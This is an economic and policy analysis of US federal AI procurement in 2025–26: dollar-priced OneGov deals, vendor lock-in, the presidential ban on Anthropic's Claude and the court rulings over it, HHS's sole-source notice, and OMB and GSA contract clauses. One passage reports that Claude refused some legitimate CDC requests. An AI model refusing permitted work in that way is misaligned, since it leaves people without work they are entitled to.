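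The former employees' accounts are stronger evidence of lock-in than the renewals, since customers who simply like a free trial also tend to stay. Some said the explicit aim had been to turn free users into paying ones, and three said a Microsoft vice-president had asked for forecasts of which customers would pay after the free period. Microsoft replied that forecasting is a routine part of business. ProPublica later reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, was looking at how Microsoft bundles Office with security and cloud services.

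*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) presents the episode as a warning about the OneGov AI deals. The comparison best fits Microsoft's 2025 agreement, which again combined a free year, this time of Copilot, with a large discount for agencies moving from G3 to G5.

This approach works less well for chatbots. An agency that adopts G5 may remove its other security software, but it could add both Claude and Gemini for less than two dollars. Even so, the AI companies have offered some of the practical help that made G5 hard to drop. xAI and Anthropic both promised help with deployment, and OpenAI's agreement includes an academy that offers training and deployment guidance, Bot Mutiny reported. This help benefits agencies, but it may also make it harder for them to leave.

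### Other reasons to discount

A vendor can recover the cost of a cheap first year without locking customers in. Farrell and Klemperer discuss "experience goods", products whose quality a buyer can judge only by using them. A nearly free trial lets buyers find out whether such a product is good, and a vendor with a good product can profit from the customers who choose to stay.

Suppose, using an invented figure, that each employee's use of an AI tool costs the vendor $60 a year. The vendor gives the first year free, and agencies with half of the employees then leave. At 10% interest, the vendor needs $132 in later profit from each remaining employee to break even. At $240 a year, the low end of normal commercial prices for AI tools, it would make $180 per employee in the first paid year. At 40% off, it would make $84 a year and need two years to break even. A vendor could therefore recover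 the cost of a dollar offer while charging governments less than businesses.

GSA attributes the discounts to its bargaining power. Its OneGov page describes the government as using more than $100 billion in annual IT spending to negotiate "as one buyer". A large buyer usually gets a discount by promising a certain volume of purchases or threatening to take its business elsewhere. GSA can't promise much volume, because its agreements don't commit any agency to buy, but it can offer a vendor publicity and easier access to customers, or offer these to a competitor instead.

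Costs may also explain part of the discount. Once a company has trained a model, adding another user account costs very little, but heavy use costs more because processing tokens takes computing power. A vendor can therefore afford to give away accounts if most people use them lightly or if it limits access to its more expensive models.

Some governments might buy little AI at the normal price. A vendor can gain by charging them less, as long as the lower price still exceeds the cost of serving them and other customers can't get it. Economists call this price discrimination, and student discounts are another example. Anthropic's remark about governments' tight budgets is consistent with this explanation.

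Government customers can also help a company sell to others. Axios's 2025 report on Anthropic's planned $1 offer noted that the government's use of AI could influence other industries. A bank may be more willing to approve a model if a federal agency with strict security rules already uses it.

Finally, a discount may earn political goodwill. Feiner suggested in *AI companies are chasing government users with steep discounts* that a government might be more reluctant to regulate AI companies harshly if its workers rely on their services. A vendor might also want to be seen helping with an administration's priorities, whatever it expects to earn from the contract.

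The explanations lead to different expectations about the terms of an offer:

| Explanation | Price | Length | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Very low at first, then above what rivals charge | A short first offer | Vendor leaves the later price open |
| Trial | Very low at first, then the normal price for everyone | Long enough to test the product | Buyer can leave freely |
| GSA's bargaining power | Lower than a smaller buyer could get | As long as GSA can obtain | Buyer promises volume or has credible alternatives |
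| Low cost per user | Cheap accounts, with charges or limits for heavy use | Can last if use stays light | None needed |
| Price-sensitive buyers | A moderate discount, still above cost | Years, while budgets stay tight | No large minimum |
| Reference customer | Lowest for early, prominent customers | Until the vendor is well known | Customer allows publicity |
| Political goodwill | A striking headline price | Follows the political calendar | Public support for government policy |

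### Testing the explanations against the offers

The change from a dollar to a metered bill fits the pattern of an introductory price. The vendors charged almost nothing while agencies were learning to use the products, and GSA's announcements of the dollar offers did not include a later price. This supports both the lock-in and the trial explanations, since both involve a low price followed by a higher one.

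The 2026 agreements announce one percentage for everyone, so an agency that has used Claude for a year gets the same 40% discount as a county that has never tried it. A vendor that wanted to exploit captive agencies would prefer to charge them more than new customers. Farrell and Klemperer find that a vendor that has to charge both groups the same price will compromise between the two. Anthropic and OpenAI have a reason to keep that price low, because states and localities couldn't use the dollar deals and many of them are potential new customers. Actual prices may still differ between old and new customers, because agencies can negotiate further on individual orders.

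The length of the new discounts is also evidence that the vendors don't plan to raise prices quickly. Both discounts last 27 months and require no minimum spend, so agencies can reduce their use or leave without paying for tokens they don't want. These terms limit later price increases, although the vendors can still change the list prices from which the discounts are calculated.

But the 27 months could themselves be a longer introductory period. If the discounts end in the winter of 2028–29 and list prices stay the same, the price of Claude will rise by two-thirds and the price of ChatGPT will double. The agency with 10,000 chat users in the earlier example would pay $316,800 more a year for Claude, or about $950,000 over three years. By the time the discounts end, it could have built several more years of work around Claude. If leaving would cost more than the increase, the agency might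 stay even if another product were just as good.

In the meantime, Google's offer provides a rough test of how locked in Claude's users are. That example agency would pay $475,200 a year for Claude, while Gemini costs 47 cents until the end of February 2027. If the agency stays with Claude, it presumably expects better results or wants to avoid the disruption of switching. If many agencies switch to Gemini this winter, that would suggest Claude's users aren't very locked in. If few do, the reason will be harder to identify, especially since agencies have no assurance that Gemini will stay cheap after February.

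GSA's bargaining power explains less of the discounts than the agency implies. California got Claude at half price four months before the national agreement, without combining its purchases with the federal government's. However, its discount applies to seats rather than tokens, and the state may have had unusual leverage. GSA's influence is easier to see in the end dates and in small agencies getting the same percentage as large ones.

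The low-cost explanation has better support, including from GSA's own list of discounts. In August 2026, GSA was advertising 70% off Adobe's document software, up to 70% off ServiceNow software and up to 80% off SAP software. Discounts on metered cloud services were often much smaller, at 20% for Microsoft's Azure and Google's own cloud services. The data company Snowflake offered up to 50% off computing, but guaranteed only 20%.

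Elastic, which makes search software, offered up to 60% off the version that customers run themselves and up to 32% off the version on a government cloud, which has server costs. Vendors seem to give bigger discounts on products that cost them little to supply. By that standard, 40% or 50% off tokens is generous, because tokens also take servers to produce.

The AI companies' own terms follow a similar pattern. OpenAI has waived its per-user fee but only halved the price of usage. Anthropic excluded the Opus models from its $1 offer, and doing so would have held down its costs. If use across civilian agencies really grew 20-fold in a year, serving them for a flat $1 was becoming much more expensive for Anthropic. But costs don't explain why vendors charged $1 per agency instead of a few dollars per user.

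Price discrimination explains the October 2026 agreement better than it explains the dollar offer. A 40% discount that lasts more than two years, has no minimum and is open to small towns is a sensible way to win customers with little money. It also keeps the lower price separate from what businesses pay, since businesses no longer get an API discount. Charging a whole department a dollar is harder to explain this way, because departments with large IT budgets could have paid more.

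The reference and goodwill explanations fit the 2025 offers best. Prices such as $1 and 42 cents attracted attention that a complicated discount would not have. But a vendor needs only a few well-known customers to reassure other buyers, so the reference motive doesn't explain extending a discount to every local government. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't name most of the agencies in its examples, which makes them less useful as references.

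The goodwill from discounts has also had limits. Six months after Anthropic's $1 offer, the president told agencies to stop using its technology. GSA asked vendors to end the 2026 agreements close to the end of the administration, so the timing is weak evidence that the offers were politically motivated.

Vendors most likely set their 2025 prices to let governments try their products, to get publicity and to compete for future customers. The 2026 terms look more like ordinary government discounts on a product that is costly to run. Lock-in may also have been a motive in both years, since any vendor benefits when customers find it hard to leave.

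### What the companies and GSA say about their aims

Anthropic said in 2025 that it was removing cost barriers so federal workers could make full use of AI, according to Washington Technology. In October 2026, it said the new agreement would let agencies apply Claude to hard problems "without a large upfront commitment". In GSA's announcement of OpenAI's agreement, OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke about efficiency, cybersecurity and better public services, and linked the work to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

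GSA has more openly presented the change in price as a planned move from testing to normal use. Laura Stanton described the early deals as trials, then in the same announcement called consumption-based access "the next logical step" now that agencies were using AI regularly.

These statements are consistent with almost every explanation above. A company that expected to charge more later would have no reason to say so when announcing a discount. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published what it spent on the $1 offers or what it hoped to earn from them.

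Outside observers have been more willing to infer a commercial plan. In Computerworld's *AI bigwigs bow to US gov't demands on pricing*, Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, said the presumption was that vendors would embed their services in agencies and eventually charge higher rates. He thought this was good for both sides. Feiner compared the dollar price to the approach of Slack, the workplace messaging company, which attracted as many users as it could in the hope that employers would keep paying. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, focused on the effect rather than the motive. FedScoop quoted her warning that agencies would have to pay for a replacement and also face the disruption of "unwinding months of institutional dependency".

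No public document establishes that Anthropic, OpenAI or any other AI company intended its OneGov discount to lock agencies in. O'Donnell and Feiner reasonably inferred that intent from the prices and from how software companies usually behave, but neither cited internal plans. The evidence of Microsoft's intent came from former employees, and ProPublica published it about three years after the company's offer. Similar accounts of the AI deals could still emerge.

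Agencies can become dependent on a supplier whether or not the supplier intended it. If an agency builds its casework system around Claude, leaving will cost the same whether Anthropic offered the discount for publicity or to trap the agency.

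## Evidence of dependence from the 2026 Claude ban and the health department

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order, which was unrelated to prices, became an unplanned test of how easily agencies can change AI suppliers. Many agencies dropped Claude within days, and five weeks later most of them could use it again. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the most complete example. In March it switched off Claude and told staff to use its other AI tools, but in October it argued that only Claude could meet its needs.

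### The dispute over permitted uses

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of the company's two lawsuits over the ban. The department had worked with those terms without calling them a security risk, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

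In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the department move to another vendor.

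On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with any agency, or that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. He also told Anthropic that he could choose from many other vendors. These positions are hard to reconcile, and any of them could have been a bargaining tactic, so they are weak evidence of how much the Pentagon needed Claude. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

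### Five weeks without Claude

Trump announced the ban in a social media post the next afternoon. He told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* interpreted this as giving the whole government six months. If so, many agencies moved much faster than they had to. They may have expected little disruption, or thought it unwise to be seen delaying.

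About an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. GSA removed Claude from the Schedule and USAi the same day. GSA's Josh Gruenbaum said the agency had also terminated Anthropic's $1 deal, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*.

In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, paused Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations. Her injunction took effect on 2 April, and GSA announced the next day that it was restoring Claude, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. GSA said it would also offer Anthropic's models in GSA Chat.

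The injunction left agencies free to stay with another supplier if they had lawful reasons, so what they did after April is also evidence of how much they wanted Claude.

### Two court rulings under two laws

In December 2026 civilian agencies can use Claude, while the Pentagon still excludes it.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The law at issue, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the Defense Secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. She found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition, that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, and that it hadn't first given the company a chance to respond. She struck down the designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and decided to bar agencies permanently from carrying out Trump's ban.

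She ruled that eight civilian agencies, including State, Treasury and GSA, had issued unlawful orders to end their use of Claude. She found that Anthropic hadn't shown that the steps taken by HHS and four other agencies were final decisions. Anthropic's free-speech claim against HHS still succeeded, but the distinction matters for judging the test because HHS may only have suspended Claude while it waited for instructions.

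In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one on 25 September to uphold Hegseth's designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law's definition is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the customer needs, and the majority held that the person's motive is irrelevant, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

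The majority's reasoning is partly about dependence. Both courts considered whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin found it undisputed that the company can't alter a deployed model or shut it down. The D.C. Circuit replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using an old version forever. Any customer who needs regular upgrades depends on its AI vendor's choices about the next model, so this dependence doesn't explain why Anthropic was a greater risk than its rivals. For the majority, Anthropic differed from them because it refused to accept the department's terms.

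Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two rulings are compatible because they apply different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They disagree more sharply about motive. Lin found that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

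On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Until the court acts, the Defense Department's inclusion in the 40% agreement is probably worth little to Anthropic.

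### How quickly agencies stopped using Claude

The documents that agencies gave Lin's court are the best record of the switch. The table combines them with press reports.

| Agency | Response to the ban | Evidence about its use of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| HHS | Ended staff access on 2 March | All staff had access, along with ChatGPT and Gemini |
| State | Told staff to cancel everything and remove Anthropic as a subcontractor | One known purchase order, for $18,960 |
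| Treasury | Removed Claude within a week | Unclear |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access immediately | Pilot phase in 2025 |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access on 3 March, pending guidance | Had Claude for Government |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model on 28 February | Possibly none yet |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Paused projects that used Claude and issued stop-work orders | Anthropic had work under way for it |
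| Defense | Gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude | In use since 2024, including on classified work |

Most civilian agencies ended access to Claude quickly, since an administrator can disable a login or block a website in minutes. This shows that they could obey the order, but not whether their work suffered. No agency appears to have published a comparison of its work with and without Claude.

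Some agencies also had little to give up because they had not had much time to build work around Claude. Washington Technology reported that the State Department's Bureau of Consular Affairs had placed its $18,960 order only that February. The personnel office was running a pilot, and the nuclear regulator was still deciding whether to allow Claude.

The nuclear security agency's response is better evidence of dependence. It told teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. They would have had less reason to stop if they could have switched models immediately. But the pause may also have been a precaution while officials worked out what the order meant, and it is unclear how long it lasted or how many projects it affected.

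The Pentagon's 180-day deadline fits the same pattern. The Pentagon had used Claude the longest, through contractors' platforms and on classified networks where every replacement needs its own security approval. Hegseth said he wanted a "seamless transition", and the long deadline suggests he didn't think one was possible in a week, despite the other vendors he had mentioned.

The ban also affected contractors. Trade associations told Lin's court that it had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that some members needed to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The associations were supporting Anthropic's case, and the passages Lin quoted include no cost figures. Some of the disruption came from the wording of Hegseth's post, which seemed to forbid all business with Anthropic. The Justice Department later told the court that military contractors could still use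 Claude for other work, Wiley Connect reported. A company that had already begun replacing Claude in all its work may have done so unnecessarily.

### The FDA's move to Gemini

The most detailed account of an actual replacement comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the part of HHS that reviews new medicines. In summer 2025 it launched Elsa, an AI tool for staff, to help speed up reviews. The FDA originally built Elsa on Claude, according to a Stat report cited in Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*.

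HHS told its employees by email on Monday 2 March that they could no longer log in to Claude through the department's systems and had to move their work to its other approved AI tools. But FDA staff could still reach Claude through Elsa just after the email arrived, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. According to a banner on an internal website, Gemini was already available in Elsa and would become its main model, and staff were encouraged to start trying it.

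The FDA could do this because staff use the model through Elsa, and they kept that tool when the agency changed the model. Gemini was already in Elsa, so the agency also avoided what is usually the slowest part of a switch, getting a new product approved and connected.

One FDA employee, who spoke to NOTUS anonymously, still expected the change to set the agency back. The employee said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was by far the most useful model for study reviews, regulatory writing and programming in R, a language for statistics. The agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and the employee said that losing Claude would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

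This prediction, which one person made on the day of the announcement, is probably too pessimistic. Elsa had been in use for less than a year, so the 18 months must include earlier preparation. Some of the training would also carry over. A reviewer who has learned to give a model a study report and a precise question can do the same with Gemini, although prompts written for Claude may need changes.

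Quality is a more serious concern. The employee doubted that Gemini could analyse complicated scientific reports as well as Claude. Drug reviewers need to know how often a model makes mistakes before relying on it, so switching models means testing again on the agency's own work. HHS hadn't answered Fierce Biotech's questions about the effect on the FDA by publication. Without figures on review times, errors or hours of retraining, nobody outside the agency can measure the effect of the change.

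In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, another part of HHS, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which unexpectedly refused some of its requests. Judge Lin found that once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it. An agency moving from Claude to Gemini could have similar problems with Google's safeguards, and might not notice them until staff were relying on the model.

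According to the same ruling, Anthropic lost business when a partner whose contract with it was worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for work on an FDA contract. The ruling doesn't name the partner or say whether the work involved Elsa. The partner was able to switch within a few months despite the size of its account, which counts against the idea that large users are trapped.

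### How much the test can show

Agencies switched from Claude in unusually easy conditions. HHS already had ChatGPT and Gemini in place, and OneGov was offering both for a dollar or less. An agency that dropped Claude today would have to pay for ChatGPT by the token, though that might not cost much more than Claude. Serving the 10,000 chat users in the earlier example would cost $495,000 a year with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $475,200 with Claude Fable 5.2. For ordinary chat, price is a small obstacle to switching compared with retraining, testing and security approval.

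The ban also came early, no more than three months after HHS had opened Claude to its whole workforce. Many employees had probably barely begun to use it, although FDA staff had been using it through Elsa since the previous summer. Agencies have since had much longer to build tools around Claude, and they now use more coding agents, which are harder to replace than a chat window, so a ban in 2028 would be a tougher test of whether they could do without it.

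Agencies' actions after April are also informative. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude through Carahsoft in May and July, and the Energy Department's top IT official said that "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which was defending its designation of Anthropic in court at the time.

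If changing supplier were very expensive, agencies that had moved to ChatGPT or Gemini would have had good reason to stay there. Their return suggests that they preferred Claude and that switching costs were low enough for them to act on that preference. Anthropic's growth figures since February are consistent with this. But agencies that had only disabled their logins had little to undo, and some, possibly including the FCC, were new customers and so were not returning at all. The evidence that agencies like Claude is therefore stronger than the evidence about how hard it would be for them to leave.

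### The health department's sole-source notice

HHS gave all its staff ChatGPT in autumn 2025 and added Claude for Government about two months later, in December. Alder reported in *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* that the deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, encouraged employees to use either one, or to ask both and compare the answers. This initial arrangement was sensible because the department had two working products and staff who could judge between them.

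The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cut off Claude in March. It isn't clear when access came back, but by October HHS was describing an existing Claude deployment that it wanted to continue. Anthropic's $1 offer was due to end on 31 October, and HHS would need a new order to keep the service.

On 19 October HHS published a notice that it intended to award Anthropic a sole-source contract, meaning one without open competition. The department called it a "limited continuity of services award" to cover the period before a competition, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarising, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls.

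The department plans to buy AI services later through a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement for repeated orders, and intends to make awards to several vendors. FedScoop couldn't establish whether the competition for those awards had started, and neither HHS nor Anthropic answered its questions.

FedScoop did not report the interim award's value or length, and it is unclear whether HHS has since signed it. The amount depends mostly on how staff use Claude. If 50,000 HHS employees used it at the rate in the earlier chat example, the department would pay about $200,000 a month with the 40% discount. If each task used five times as many tokens, as it might with AI agents, the bill would be about $1 million a month. The award's length also matters. At these illustrative rates, three months of chat would cost about $600,000, a minor purchase for a large department, while two years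 of heavy agent use would cost about $24 million.

GSA and Anthropic announced the 40% discount eight days after the notice. There is no public evidence that it changed the department's plan. The discount gave HHS a known reduction for the interim period, and a short award is easier because there is no minimum spend, so HHS can stop buying when the competition ends. HHS may still have to consider other vendors before choosing Claude, because GSA tells agencies that competition rules apply to discounted orders.

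### An admission of dependence or a stopgap

The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission that HHS depends on Claude. If leaving was too troublesome or expensive, she said, the department had negotiated badly despite many warnings. She also thought the department had described fairly ordinary chatbot services, making its claim that only one company could provide them questionable. Avoiding the trouble of switching, she said, is "not a normal justification" for skipping competition.

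The department's own statements support her on the last point. In December it had told staff that ChatGPT and Claude could answer the same questions. In March HHS told Claude users to move to its other tools, and its spokeswoman said the same day that ChatGPT and Gemini remained available for official work. It therefore seems unlikely that Claude was the only product able to draft and summarise in October.

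HHS reached that conclusion by defining its requirement as the continuation of the Claude service it already had. No other company can supply Claude, but the same argument would work for any product an agency already uses, including ChatGPT. When a dollar trial leads to this kind of award, even a short one, the vendor gains an advantage it didn't win in a competition.

There are also reasons to believe the department when it says the award is temporary. A competition for a department of this size can easily take months. HHS published its notice less than two weeks before the dollar offer ended, when Anthropic hadn't yet announced its next price, and without an award its staff could have lost Claude for the second time in a year. HHS has also told vendors that it wants several suppliers, which it would have little reason to plan if it had given up on leaving Claude.

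The wording of the notice may overstate HHS's dependence on Claude. Officials normally have to justify a sole-source award by arguing that only one supplier can do the job, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate how special the product is. HHS may have described Claude as irreplaceable because the procedure called for it. That would be poor procurement practice, as Tillipman says, but it wouldn't mean that HHS was unable to switch.

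HHS also knew when it gave staff Claude in December 2025 that the offer was temporary, and it could have started a competition in the spring or summer. The ban partly excuses this, since few officials would have planned to buy Claude in March, but they could have done so by mid-April, when six months still remained.

HHS would be locked in only if it wanted to leave Claude and couldn't, and there is no sign that it wanted to. Its staff may prefer Claude, as the FDA employee did. Most likely, HHS could manage without Claude, as it did in March, but didn't want to disrupt its staff again and put off the competition for too long. This mild dependence would become serious if HHS kept extending the interim award, or if it wrote the competition's requirements so closely around its current Claude service that rivals had no real chance.

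### When the government removes the supplier

The October notice illustrates the risk that HHS would stay with a supplier because leaving was troublesome. The ban in February illustrates a different risk, because the president took away a supplier that some HHS staff badly wanted to keep, and his reasons were unrelated to health or the quality of the product.

Having a second approved product, as HHS did, helps with both, while price terms help only with the first. A 40% discount until January 2029 is worth nothing to an agency ordered to stop using Claude. The lack of a minimum spend is more useful, since an agency that pays only for the tokens it uses loses no prepaid money if a ban comes.

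A political ban can also affect more products than an agency expects. The State Department's instruction to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor shows that officials had to look for Claude inside other companies' services. An agency that buys both Claude and Perplexity's tool might think it has two independent suppliers, but both products can run on the same model.

Removing one vendor makes agencies more dependent on those that remain. HHS went from three chat products to two overnight. According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson warned in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic at the Pentagon would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a designation. The 2018 law covers federal purchasing broadly, so the head of a civilian department could probably try to use it the same way.

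Vendors can also interrupt an agency's work. The Pentagon based its case against Anthropic on this fear, and the D.C. Circuit took seriously the risk that an overly restricted model could fail during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them, which makes a sudden shutdown unlikely. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are a more ordinary example of safeguards designed for the public interfering with legitimate government work.

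Officials have given agencies little help in judging how likely another ban is. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". A day later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, posted that the company was still designated a supply-chain risk. Tillipman told FedScoop that the two statements contradicted each other.

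Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that the D.C. Circuit's ruling may make contractors more careful about publicising disagreements with the Defense Department. Agencies learned about Anthropic's dispute from the press weeks before the ban. If vendors keep such disputes private, an agency could lose its supplier without warning.

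## Rules and contract terms that limit dependence

Federal rules against depending on a single AI vendor predate the dollar offers. On 3 April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI, and in autumn 2026 GSA adopted a standard contract clause for AI. Both help an agency keep control of its data and prepare to change models, but they do little about the cost of rebuilding its work on another vendor's product.

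### What the White House memorandum requires

In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) warned agencies against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". His instructions are generally binding where he wrote "must" and advisory where he wrote "should".

| Subject | Binding duty | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Contracts must include terms that address vendor lock-in | Ask for proposals that reduce lock-in, and look for vendors new to government |
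| Data ownership | Contracts must set out what each side owns and how the vendor may use agency data | Adopt procedures that permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without consent |
| Portability | Part of the lock-in terms, with no set format or deadline | Plan the transfer of data as soon as the agency decides not to renew |
| Pricing transparency | Part of the lock-in terms, with no set content | Consider favouring vendors with uniform public prices and no minimum spend, tied products or exclusive discounts |
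| Testing | Contracts must let the agency evaluate the product regularly, using data the agency has defined | Keep the test data from the vendor, and decide in advance what would justify ending use |

The duty on lock-in is loose. Vought lists possible protections, including data portability, rights to code written under the contract and transparent prices, but adds that protections can vary. An agency could arguably comply by including a basic export right without any limit on future prices. The memorandum sets no penalty for leaving these protections out.

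Vought suggests that agencies count it against a vendor if it offers incentives to concentrate spending. Two of the current offers resemble such incentives. Microsoft gave free Copilot only to customers on its G5 plan, and Google discounts its own cloud services. Anthropic's and OpenAI's offers fit the advice better because they require no minimum spend.

The memorandum covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and any renewal or extension after that date. It doesn't mention orders under an existing Schedule contract, which is how most agencies buy through OneGov. An agency that requests quotes for Claude today is in effect issuing a new solicitation, so it is safer to assume the duties apply to its order. GSA describes its AI agreements as supporting M-25-22, but they may not contain every required term, so the ordering agency should check.

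The memorandum exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems, and common products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. It also doesn't bind the states and cities that can now buy Claude and ChatGPT at the federal discount, so they need their own protections.

### GSA's AI contract clause

The first draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March, would have given agencies much more specific rights. Vendors would have had to provide tools for exporting all government data in open formats, including conversation histories, uploaded documents and custom knowledge bases, as well as prompts, which the draft defined as government data. The export would have had to be complete enough for another system to reconstruct the data and the links within it.

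The draft also required vendors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies use the old and new models side by side before a replacement, with an overlap of at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. Agencies could use that time to check whether their tools still worked with the new model.

Other rights were weaker than they looked. The government would own any customisation made for it, including changes from further training, but the vendor would keep the underlying model. Ownership would stop the vendor from selling the customised version to others, but it would not let the agency run that version elsewhere. The agency and vendor could also agree to change the portability terms in an individual order, so a vendor in a strong position could ask for weaker terms.

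Industry objected mainly to other parts of the draft. Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that critics attacked the draft's broad scope, the government's unlimited licence to use the product, and a ban on foreign components that extended to open-source data and research. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell to the government, warned that burdensome terms could drive companies out of the market. Its members benefit from lighter rules, but losing suppliers would also make agencies more dependent on the remaining ones.

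GSA published a revised clause on 17 June. It kept the export requirement and added 30 days' notice before a vendor discontinues or replaces a model, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026). The revision also narrowed the clause to large language models, the type behind Claude and ChatGPT. It limited the government's licence to the work in each contract and replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to maximise the use of American-controlled models. Vendors would not have to disclose source code or model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

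The revision created a new problem for open models by requiring contractors to pass duties down to the developer of any model they used, even a developer with no connection to the government. Nvidia argued that this would exclude developers who publish models for anyone to download, because they couldn't carry out the duties (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, complained that it would be responsible for products it didn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The contractors' association PSC (2026) also called the duties on these developers unworkable.

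Nvidia had a commercial reason to defend open models, because it sells the chips that run them. Still, a developer that only publishes a model never receives the agency's data, so it can hardly promise to protect it.

GSA largely accepted this in the final clause, announced on 28 September. The duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors also don't have to pass on the foreign-control requirements for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. This exception doesn't cover models with only their weights published, which include many popular open models.

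GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. GSA planned to add it to Schedule contracts in a 6 November update, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, so an agency covered by it doesn't have to negotiate each point.

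Will's account lists no change to the export requirement, so it probably survived. According to the blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the final clause also combines notice of a model change with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. The post recommends the same structure to private companies. An agency should confirm that its own contract includes both rights before relying on them.

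The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, saw many improvements in the clause but thought parts of it could still deter companies from selling to government. The final text lets the government suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. This change makes it easier for the government to leave a vendor, but it wouldn't protect an agency's staff from losing a product they want to keep, as many did in February.

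### Usage records as a source of bargaining power

A vendor can learn a lot about how much a customer needs its product. If it sees an agency run its main caseload through Claude every day, it has reason to think the agency would pay more.

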